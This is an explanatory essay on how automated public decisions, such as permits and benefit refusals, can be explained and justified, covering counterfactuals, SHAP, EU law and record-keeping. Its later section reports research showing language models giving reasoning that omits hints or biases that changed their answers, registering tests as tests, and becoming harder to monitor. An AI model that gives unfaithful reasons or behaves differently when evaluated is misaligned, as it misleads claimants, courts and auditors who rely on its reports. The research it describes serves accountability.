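Suppose a residence permit requires 10 points. Applicants get 2 points for each year they have lived in the country and 1 point for each €1,000 they have saved. A woman who has lived there for three years and saved €2,000 has 6 + 2 = 8 points, so the immigration office refuses her application.

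The office could give her a counterfactual explanation, which states what difference in her case would have changed the outcome. A program finds this by altering her details and rerunning the system until the answer becomes yes. The office then tells her that she would have got the permit with savings of €4,000.

She would also have got it with four years' residence, so the office influences what she does by choosing which fact to mention. If it mentions only savings, she may borrow €2,000 at high interest when she could have waited until spring. If it mentions only residence, she may wait a year when a brother would have given her the money. The choice also affects whether she notices mistakes. If she has lived there for four years and a clerk typed three, she will notice the error if the letter mentions residence, but not if it mentions only savings.

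The office could instead tell her how much each input counted. Software for this often compares the applicant with an average one. If the average applicant has five years' residence and €3,000, he scores 13. The woman scores 5 points less, 4 because of her shorter residence and 1 because of her smaller savings. SHAP, a popular technique, divides up the difference roughly this way. She learns that her short residence hurt her most. But she can't tell from these figures how much more she needs, and the figures would change if the office compared her with a different group.

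If the office publishes the points table and the pass mark, an applicant can read the model, check the arithmetic, work out how any change in her details would have affected the result, and advise her neighbour. This is possible only if somebody built the system to be readable or was willing to replace it with one that is. Even then, she can't tell from the table why a year in the country should be worth as much as €2,000.

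A system-level justification would address that question by explaining publicly why the whole decision system distributes benefits and burdens as it does, and who answers for it. The minister might say that the government wants residents who have put down roots and can support themselves. She would also have to admit that the table is hard on young people and on anyone who sends money home to relatives. No program can provide this justification, because a person has to defend the choices. It won't get the woman her permit, but it gives her, a journalist or a member of parliament reasons they can challenge.

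### When thousands of inputs interact

The permit system is easy to explain because an extra year of residence always adds 2 points, however much the applicant has saved. Suppose the office instead multiplied years of residence by savings in thousands of euros, so that three years and €2,000 gave 3 × 2 = 6. The score would be zero without both residence and savings. If SHAP takes zero as its starting point, it credits each input with 3. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but a poor guide to how the applicant could raise her score, since another year would add 2 points and another €1,000 would add 3.

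A model with 1,000 interacting inputs is too complicated to read, and it has many more possible counterfactuals than a simpler one. A program could change any single input or any of the 499,500 pairs, but many of these changes, such as a different birth year, would be useless to the applicant. Someone has to choose a few counterfactuals to mention, and she has no way to work out the rest.

Engineers sometimes build a simple model that imitates a complicated AI system, then explain the simple model instead. They can test the imitation by giving both new cases and comparing the answers. If the two agree in 95 cases out of 100, the simple model is a fair guide to the system in general, but a person affected by a decision doesn't know whether their case is one where the two disagree.

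### How a program chooses a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the best-known defence of counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They think an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that none of these requires knowing how the model works inside. Agencies could also give counterfactuals without revealing their code.

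Their program looks for the smallest change that would produce the desired result. It searches for altered details *x′* that minimise

**λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)**

Here *x* is the applicant's real details, *f* is the model's score and *y′* is the score she needs. The first part is large when the score for the altered details is far from *y′*, and the program raises λ until that score is close enough. The second part, *d*, measures how far the altered details are from the real ones.

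Wachter and colleagues suggest comparing a year with a sum of money by dividing each change by how much people typically vary on that input. Suppose permit applicants typically differ from the median by two years and by €5,000 in savings. One more year then counts as 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and €2,000 more in savings counts as 2,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.4, so the program recommends saving, the smaller change. In a poorer town where applicants' savings typically differ by only €2,000, the same €2,000 counts as 1, so the program recommends waiting, even though the woman's own situation is the same.

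Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters with data on American law students. They trained a small neural network, which still had 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then asked what changes to a student's data would make it predict an average result. With a crude measure of distance, one black student would have had to be white and have an earlier grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the measure they preferred, the student would have had to be white and score 33.5 instead of 28 in the exam.

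Both answers show that the network treated the student differently because of race. But the method can easily miss discrimination. When the program used the preferred measure, none of its answers to white students included race as a factor, although the same network favoured them. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual which leaves out race is no evidence that race was irrelevant, and that statistics on many cases are better for finding systematic bias.

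### Pamuk's case against both technical explanations

In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, judges explanations by how they change the balance of power between citizens, officials and AI specialists. She accepts that a correct counterfactual explanation gives people more power to get what they want, but objects that it also gives the state more power over how they live.

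The woman who learns that she needs €4,000 can follow this advice or ignore it, but can't judge whether it makes sense or whether a better route exists. Pamuk says she takes it "on authority", which makes her position close to deference. The advice also implies that she was refused because she lacked something, and it leaves the points table unquestioned.

The danger is greatest when a person can't risk ignoring the advice. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents how to lower their risk score, perhaps by keeping appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. Most parents would obey to keep their child, even if nobody could tell them why moving would make the child safer.

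Social workers already give parents instructions like these. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a social worker, and that a social worker's reasons tend to make more sense than a correlation in a database. She adds that people who follow a model's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

Defenders of counterfactuals have a good answer to part of this objection. The immigration office had power over the woman before it explained anything, and refusing her without a reason would make her even more dependent on it. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. If the office mentions both savings and residence, it hardly steers her. But Pamuk points out that most current methods produce only a few, and some of the best produce one. Pamuk's objection is therefore weak for the points table but much stronger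 for a model with 1,000 inputs, where even ten honest suggestions leave out almost all of them.

She has a different objection to technical transparency, by which she means disclosing a model's design and using techniques such as SHAP to show what influenced its output. This gives the public more information than most people can read, but not what they would need to interpret it, so someone has to explain it to them. Officials often don't understand their own systems, so they hire specialists, frequently from the companies that built them. These specialists choose what to simplify and leave out. They also have to decide what counts as bias, which is partly a moral question, even though voters can't remove them.

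The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* supports Pamuk's premise that governments often buy AI tools from private vendors, which makes it even harder for the public to know what the government is doing. Pamuk thinks disclosure mainly helps specialists unless other institutions keep those specialists in check, but she doesn't want less of it.

### What officials would have to justify

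Officials could try to justify one person's result or the model's rule. Pamuk thinks counterfactuals and technical transparency focus on these two justifications, and that both can be impossible to give in terms that make sense. If a parent's shopping habits raise her risk score, a specialist can report that fact, but perhaps nobody can explain why shopping should count.

Pamuk wants officials to defend the system's goal, how well its designers trained it to meet that goal, and its effects on different groups. They can do this even if nobody can explain the link between shopping and risk. For example, they can say why they chose to predict whether a child will enter foster care, and how many needless investigations they would accept for each child they protect.

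Ordinary people have to be able to understand these reasons, which must appeal to values as well as facts. Pamuk thinks the standards should come from politics, because a new scoring system creates winners and losers much as a new budget does. Lawyers can check the system against existing law, but a lawful system can still be unfair. Citizens need reasons they can challenge at a hearing, in the press or in street protests. Pamuk doesn't expect every citizen to accept the government's reasons, which may be openly partisan.

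### Visas, exam grades and child protection

In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other groups the government considers terrorist. Students with such posts would lose their visas. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government didn't show the students any evidence or explain how it used the tool, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of these revocations had started with it.

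Pamuk imagines what each kind of explanation would have added. A student given a counterfactual might learn that she would still have her visa if she had deleted two phrases about Israel. Other foreign students would quickly know what not to write, but not whether the policy was justified. A list of influential inputs might show that verses from the Quran counted heavily. This would look like bias, though specialists would have to check whether the context of the verses mattered. Pamuk would ask officials how they defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used to train the model, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real sympathiser.

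Pamuk is right that these questions go deeper, but she undervalues the counterfactual. A student who knows that she lost her visa over a slogan has something specific to show a judge. The student may need that more than a system-level justification, since foreign students can't vote. Pamuk describes citizens as people in whose name the government set up the system. The students, like the woman who wants a permit, depend on citizens to take up their cause.

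Pamuk's most successful example is the British government's handling of school exams in 2020. The pandemic forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. The exams regulator instead used an algorithm to assign grades based on each school's past results, pupils' earlier exam results and teachers' rankings. Almost 40% of pupils got lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost the most.

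A counterfactual would have been little use to a clever pupil at a school with poor past results. She might have done better at another school, but she couldn't change that in August. The algorithm's weights would have shown that school size affected grades, but not whether it should. According to Pamuk, the useful explanation was the government's account of its aims, which were to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years. People could see how this had hurt particular schools. Pupils protested, the government went back to teachers' grades, and the head of the regulator and the education department's top civil servant left their jobs. Pamuk notes that the algorithm had broken no discrimination law, so the public was applying its own standard of fairness.

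The A-level case is good evidence that people can judge a system without studying its code. It is weaker evidence about opaque models, since the A-level algorithm followed written rules rather than rules learned from data. The pupils also had the unusual advantage of getting their grades on the same morning and being able to compare them with their teachers' predictions. People who lose a benefit one at a time, over several years, may never discover that anyone else has the same complaint.

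The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the risk score for child abuse, is Pamuk's example of transparency without accountability. Staff who answer calls about possible abuse use the score to help decide whether to send an investigator. Allegheny County published its methods and much of its data, paid for outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch its staff at work.

Experts still disagree about whether the tool discriminates. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the score. The writer Virginia Eubanks argues that the tool discriminates against the poor. Pamuk says county officials have never explained their choices and trade-offs in a public forum where the families most affected could hear them.

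A public hearing would help with the trade-offs, such as how many families the county may investigate needlessly to protect one child. It wouldn't settle whether the score is biased, because officials can't describe its effects on black families until somebody measures them. Pamuk's justification therefore depends on the specialists she worries about.

### A right to reasons, with free help

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) offers a way to make specialists work for the people affected. It bases a right to explanation on people's need for what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around them, and correct mistakes. This matters most in institutions people can't avoid, such as a welfare office, where officials have more power and information than they do.

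Vredenburgh illustrates the problem with Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled service jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. She points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who knows only that she scored "red" can't tell what the test is supposed to measure or whether it predicts well how she would do the job.

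Vredenburgh would therefore require institutions to state the relevant rule, the main reasons for it, and what generally helps people meet it. A bank, for example, would tell a customer what makes people more likely to repay their loans. This is different from giving her a counterfactual about the model, such as that closing an old account would have raised her score.

She accepts that a personalised explanation for everyone would cost too much, and that many people wouldn't understand a general one. She proposes free experts and advocates to help them. In Indiana, a pilot programme automated welfare applications, and people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" but had no caseworker to ring to ask which form they had forgotten. An adviser who sees hundreds of these notices can explain each one and may also spot the same mistake in many of them.

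This answers much of Pamuk's worry about private specialists, as long as the advisers don't depend on the company that sold the system. Opaque models remain a problem. Vredenburgh would explain them with simplified rules and would rule some out altogether. She thinks that if a system imposes serious harms or decides what people are entitled to, they must have a chance to learn how to comply. She allows rougher explanations for competitive benefits such as jobs, provided no applicant is at a disadvantage in understanding them.

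The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can get the kind of explanation people want from an automated system, and recommends judging systems by their outcomes. That would help a government choose between two systems, but it does little for someone the better system has wrongly refused.

### How little the law might require

The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think agencies can meet existing legal standards with much less. By Pamuk's account, they argued in a 2019 article that an agency doesn't have to show an intuitive connection between a model's inputs and its decision. Pamuk concedes that they may be right about current law but argues that democracy requires more. If they are right, citizens who want system-level justifications probably can't get them from a court and will have to persuade legislators.

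However, even a modest explanation can fail to meet the law. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a system to check the reasons that California counties gave in 50 disputed decisions about CalFresh, the state's food assistance programme. A language model turned the programme's rules into logical statements, and the researchers put each county's stated reason and the facts of the case into a similar form. Software then tested whether the statements could all be true together and, if they couldn't, identified the rule that caused the conflict.

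Some explanations in the test contained legal violations even though they looked reasonable and complete to a human reader. For example, a letter might give income over a limit as the reason for refusing a household that the law exempted from that limit. All 50 cases came from appeals, so the sample can't show how common such letters are. A faulty letter doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, but it may lead the applicant to appeal on the wrong ground or not appeal at all. A legally valid letter may still not give the real reason for the decision, and this problem is worse when a language model writes the letter.

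### What Europeans can ask for

European law gives people more protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these seriously affect them, though there are exceptions, including for decisions that a national law authorises. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its non-binding preamble, and in 2017 Wachter and colleagues concluded that there was no binding right to one.

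Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have changed this. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, was the Court's first interpretation of the rule on automated decisions, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court treated the score calculated by SCHUFA, a credit agency, as a decision. Otherwise, an applicant could have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling did not settle how much the agency had to explain.

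The CJEU answered this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of other people's scores to check hers against.

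The Court took a different approach. According to its own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the woman can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her just an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

The ruling largely supports defenders of counterfactuals, since it treats what-if information as one suitable way to explain a decision. It also supports Pamuk's view that disclosure does little for someone who can't interpret it. But a single convenient counterfactual probably wouldn't satisfy the Court. If the immigration office told the woman only that she needed €4,000, she still wouldn't know how it had used her years of residence.

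These GDPR rights don't clearly cover decisions in which an official makes a real choice with the help of AI. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers many of them. It lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. She has this right when an organisation relies on the output of certain "high-risk" systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include some in migration, education, employment and access to essential services. A points table that a person wrote would probably not count as AI under the Act, but a model that had learned from past permit decisions would.

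It is less clear when people can use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the obligations for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. But the Act's general starting date did not move, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk obligations, so the postponement may not cover it.

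A refused applicant could therefore argue that her right already exists. The agency could answer that no system counts as high-risk under this part of the Act until the classification rules apply in December 2027. The agency's reading seems safer to plan around until a court decides. The wait may be longer for some older systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the Commission's original proposal, says that high-risk systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

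An applicant also has to know that AI played a part before she can ask about it. Article 26(11) creates a separate duty to tell her, but it is one of the high-risk obligations that the Omnibus postponed. The Act also requires companies that sell high-risk systems to give technical information to the agencies that use them. But Article 86 lets only the person affected ask about her own case, so a citizen who wants to know why the government values a year of residence at €2,000 will have to ask the minister.

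## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real reasons

The *Chenery* rule holds an American agency to the reasons it gave when it decided, but this is little help to a claimant if those weren't the real reasons. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests requiring reasons from AI systems too. He thinks new ways of checking those reasons could give the public a better guarantee than it gets from human agencies. That guarantee depends on whether a language model's explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it states what actually produced the output and isn't merely plausible.

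### How a model writes a decision and a reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and puts them through many layers of calculation. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

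Suppose an agency gives a model a benefit claim and asks for a decision followed by a reason. Once the model has written "refuse", it calculates which words are likely to follow a refusal of a claim like this one. Many refusal letters mention insufficient recent employment, so the model may give that as its reason. This sentence can't have produced the refusal, which came first. It may still be accurate, because the same facts in the file could have influenced both, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that. If an official asks for the reason a week later in a new session, the model has only the file and the old letter to work from, as an outsider would.

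Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trains its models to produce a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Each sentence becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the next one, so the reasoning can affect the decision, much as working on paper affects the answer to a sum. But much of what is in the model's activations is not written out, and training that rewards correct answers does not ensure that the text mentions everything that influenced them.

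*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can mislead its reader. The file alone may have determined the refusal, so that the reasoning only justifies it. The model may need the extra calculation that writing more tokens allows, even though the words don't describe it. Or the choice of words may encode information that people can't see. A reviewer could find the same sensible paragraph about employment in all three cases.

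The claimant normally sees only the letter. The agency may not have the full chain of thought either, because developers are often reluctant to release text that competitors could use to train their own models.

### Planting a hint

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of whether a model's chain of thought mentions what changed its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

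The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a statement that an expert favoured a certain answer and a label on the question giving the supposed answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had worked, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer can't assume that a thorough explanation is an honest one. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

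In a benefits office, the hint might be a note in the file that a colleague leans towards refusing the claim. If the note changes the model's decision but its stated reasons are only about employment, the claimant will argue about employment and nobody will check the note.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. He ran 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. This took 41,832 runs, and in 10,276 of them the model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often.

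The share of hints acknowledged in the reasoning also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. This is discouraging for government, because claimants' files contain expert opinions and earlier decisions.

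These percentages depend heavily on the grading method. Young's main grader was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4. He also used a second method, combining a keyword search with a panel of three models, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For one model the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's, perhaps because his hints were more explicit and his grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. An agency therefore can't judge how honest a model's reasoning is from a single percentage. But even by Young's figure, about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's explanations didn't mention the hint that had changed its answer.

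Young also did a rough keyword count to see where the models acknowledged the hint. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. It may also be that the models were told only to select an answer, and a short answer has little room for anything else. In either case, a reviewer who reads only the text meant for the claimant will miss a lot, and should ask for the reasoning as well.

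*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested small open models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any summary leaves something out, and an account of five considerations can be true even if it omits a sixth. This is a reasonable defence of the text as a description, but it is less useful to a court, because the omitted consideration may be the unlawful one.

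### Whether the explanation predicts the next decision

Researchers can use hints to find out what a model's reasoning leaves out, and can delete steps to test whether the ones it includes affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test of 16 leading models in which researchers removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For most general-purpose models, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time, though it did so more often for some models with special training in reasoning. The tasks were judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving maths problems. A model may not need every step for such tasks, or may make the same point twice, so the result shows that many sentences were unnecessary but not that they were false.

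Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test more like the one for officials who have read a vaccine panel's report, which was to ask them about a group the panel hadn't considered. A model decided a case and explained its decision. Other AI models then predicted how it would decide a similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. They measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

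**(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)**

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation added 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about how the model decides that an outsider would lack.

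But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all the predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although an official who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

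Mayne and colleagues found that when the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled most often about education and occupation, while sex and race made no difference. As far as they could tell, the misleading explanations were not mainly attempts to hide prejudice. The models seemed to describe badly how they used the facts that mattered most to the task. A claimant refused because of her occupation would be no better off than if the model had concealed the reason.

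Developers publish too little for an agency to look up how faithful the newest models' reasoning is. Davies and Bearman examined the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none of them reports a full set of tests for the three ways in which reasoning can mislead. Anthropic's internal tests still find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated in September that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that its chain of thought reveals less about its behaviour. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

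### Reading the activations

If a model's written reasons are unreliable, a reviewer might prefer to examine the calculation itself. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers in that calculation, called activations, represent. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that translates a list of activations into a paragraph of English and then back into numbers. If the new numbers are close to the original ones, the paragraph has probably kept much of the information.

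*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that when Claude worked on a standard set of programming problems, the decoded paragraphs indicated in 26% of cases that the model was registering the problem as a test. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had let Anthropic use their data. Claude's written answers gave no sign of such a high rate. A model that distinguishes tests from real work might behave differently in the two, so an auditor who uses obviously invented benefit claims could get reassuring results that don't apply to real claims.

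A decoded paragraph can also contain false claims, and it varies with the layer of the model it comes from, so the commentary recommends checking any finding by other means. Suppose a reviewer decodes the activations behind a refusal and reads "the applicant is foreign". Even if this is right, it shows only that the model registered a fact in the file, not that the fact affected the decision. Anthropic's researchers changed a model's output in some examples by editing the decoded text, which is better evidence of a cause, but only for those examples.

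A tribunal would also need access to the model's activations, which an agency that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Caputo hopes interpretability will eventually let courts check the substance of decisions in ways they can't with human administrators, but he calls this speculative. For now, the method is more useful to developers and specialist auditors, who can use it to decide what to test next.

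### Officials also rationalise

People are often wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about quality and nobody mentioned position. A caseworker who dislikes a claimant's manner may likewise find a gap in the claimant's employment record and believe the gap was the reason for the decision. Officials also sometimes give reasons they know are false, as the Commerce Department apparently did about the census.

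So it would be unfair to reject AI systems merely because their stated reasons can differ from their real ones. But courts rely on other pressures to keep an official honest. She signs the decision, a lawyer can question her under oath, and she may lose her job if she lies. These pressures don't apply to a model, so any sanction has to fall on the officials who chose it or the company that sold it, and they may know no more than the claimant about why it refused the claim.

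A model also repeats the same mistake across more cases than a single caseworker would. An office with 200 caseworkers has 200 sets of prejudices, which partly cancel out, and a claimant who applies again may get someone more sympathetic. But if the agency replaces them all with one model that wrongly refuses 2% of claims because of the same misunderstanding, those refusals may all affect the same group of people, and applying again won't help them.

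The same uniformity makes a mistake easier to correct once somebody has found it. In his 2025 paper, Caputo writes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people. He cites research on risk scores in criminal justice, which can be fairly simple formulas, so the point about explanation may not hold for language models. But an agency can run the same case through any model again with one fact changed, such as nationality. It can't do this with a caseworker, who would remember the file or guess what the test was for.

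### Changing one fact

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran this kind of test on decisions similar to a government office's. They gave seven models 2,500 loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one factor, such as the applicant's sex or religion, and looked for cases where the decision flipped. If the factor had no effect, about equal numbers of decisions should have flipped in each direction. They called a factor hidden if it had a clear effect but was cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of the flips.

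Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of files with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and found that his good credit outweighed them in the other. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that file.

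A benefits agency could do the same. Suppose the law makes nationality irrelevant to a benefit. The agency takes 200 real files and runs each one twice through a stored copy of the model that decides its claims, first with the applicant as a citizen and then as a foreigner. The two versions get different decisions in 14 files.

This number means little by itself, because a program picks each token partly by chance, so the model may refuse a borderline claim in one run and grant it in the next. The agency therefore also runs the 200 files twice with nothing changed. If 12 decisions differ between these identical runs, 14 is roughly what chance would produce. If only 2 differ, nationality has almost certainly affected some decisions, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 240 comparisons.

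Some operators switch off the model's random choice of words, and identical runs then nearly always produce the same decision. But a trivial edit might still change the decision in a borderline case. The agency should check by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the file's reference number, and counting how many decisions change.

The direction of the 14 flips shows whether foreigners lose overall. Suppose the model refused the foreigner and granted the citizen in 13 files, and did the reverse in one. If nationality made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 13 or more of the 14 would go the same way only about once in 550 tests. That result would suggest bias against foreigners even if the identical runs had differed in 12 files, because random variation should hurt citizens and foreigners equally. Foreigners would have received 12 fewer grants than citizens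 across the 200 files, a gap of 6 percentage points. With such a small sample, the true gap could easily be anywhere between about 2 and 10 points.

If the flips instead divided evenly, 7 against foreigners and 7 in their favour, the test would show no overall disadvantage. But if only 2 files had differed between the identical runs, nationality would still be affecting individual decisions, helping some foreigners and hurting others, which this law doesn't allow.

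The test can't show *why* nationality affects the model's decision. The word "Syrian" might affect it through an assumption about missing documents, for instance. The test also doesn't measure the effect of facts the agency left unchanged. Even if no decisions flip, a foreign-sounding name or place of birth might still count against people. The agency could change those too, but the resulting files might be unrealistic. Arcuschin and colleagues' software, for example, produced a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. In their study, a quality check removed 42% of the planned factors, mostly to avoid comparisons in which more than one thing had changed.

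The test also does not identify which of the 14 applicants were affected by their nationality, since ordinary variation probably caused some of the flips. To learn about her own case, a claimant needs her file run several more times with each nationality. If the model refuses her in 18 of 20 runs as a foreigner but only 3 of 20 as a citizen, she has strong evidence that her nationality contributed to the refusal.

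She can then compare this evidence with her letter. If the letter gives insufficient employment as the reason, but the model usually grants the claim of a citizen with the same employment record, the letter omits a factor that changed the result. A court could reject the agency's explanation on this evidence without understanding activations. Under the *Chenery* rule, the agency couldn't then substitute a better reason, so it would have to decide her claim again.

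## Records, change control and audits

To rerun a refused claim with one fact changed, an agency needs the file exactly as it entered the model and the version of the model that decided the claim. It usually can't recover these after someone complains, so someone has to decide what to keep before the system handles its first claim.

### What to keep, and for whom

Cobbe and colleagues, who argued that courts could review opaque models, offer a method for making that choice. They divide the life of an automated decision into four stages and twelve steps. Commissioning includes defining the problem, assessing the system's likely impact and buying it. Model building includes collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model. Decision-making covers the system's deployment, its use on individual cases and the consequences for people. Investigation consists of audits and disclosure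 to outsiders.

At each step, the people in charge decide what to record by asking who might have to answer for that part of the work, and to whom. The managers who bought the system may have to tell a parliamentary committee why they wanted it and what it replaced. An auditor may ask the developers which data they left out. A court will want to know what the caseworker had in front of her when she signed.

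Records from before the first decision matter because people settle many of the contested questions then. Cobbe and colleagues mention an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the program had rated black people medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that, at any given score, roughly the same share of black and white defendants did reoffend. In practice a program can't meet both standards of fairness, so somebody has to choose between them. A legislator can challenge that choice without reading any code, but only if the agency recorded what it chose and why.

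Once the system is running, the records have to show what people did. A manual may require caseworkers to read every attachment, but it is not evidence that they did so on a given day.

Cobbe and colleagues advise against keeping every record. Storage costs money, and a reviewer with ten million log entries may never find the relevant one. Benefit files also contain details of people's illnesses and debts, so a large archive puts those people at risk if it leaks or if the police take an interest in it. Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping only what is relevant to a likely reviewer, in a form the reviewer can understand, and recording who looks at it. This is sensible, but it leaves the agency to judge what is relevant, and an agency with an embarrassing system may decide to keep very little.

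### The record of one refusal

Consider again the woman whose seven months of maternity leave appeared in the agency's database as unemployment. Suppose the agency now uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that a claim fails the legal conditions, and a caseworker signs the decision. A good record of her refusal might contain the following:

| Item | Entry | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
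| Legal rule | Refuse after more than six months' unemployment; maternity leave does not count | Tribunal, court |
| Model version | 4.2, in use since 3 March | Auditor |
| Inputs | Eight months without work, all coded "unemployed"; employer's letter attached but not entered | Claimant, tribunal |
| Output | 83% probability that the claim fails | Auditor |
| Threshold | Recommend refusal at 70% or above; head of benefits approved this on 12 January | Legislature, auditor |
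| Official's action | Accepted the recommendation after 1 minute 50 seconds; did not open the attachment | Supervisor |
| Reasons given | More than six months' unemployment | Claimant, court |
| Route of appeal | Internal review within 30 days, then the tribunal | Claimant |

The tribunal could have overturned this refusal with the employer's letter alone, but the record also shows how the mistake happened. Her leave was listed as unemployment in the database, nobody entered the letter, and the caseworker didn't open it. The agency has probably refused other mothers for the same reason, and it can now search for them.

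The threshold is on the list because it is a policy decision. If the head of benefits lowers it from 70% to 60%, the system will recommend refusing more people even though neither the law nor the model has changed.

If a language model decides the claim, the agency also has to keep the model's full instructions, any documents it retrieved, its reasoning text and the settings that control its random choice of words. Otherwise, a later run may produce a different answer for reasons unrelated to the claimant.

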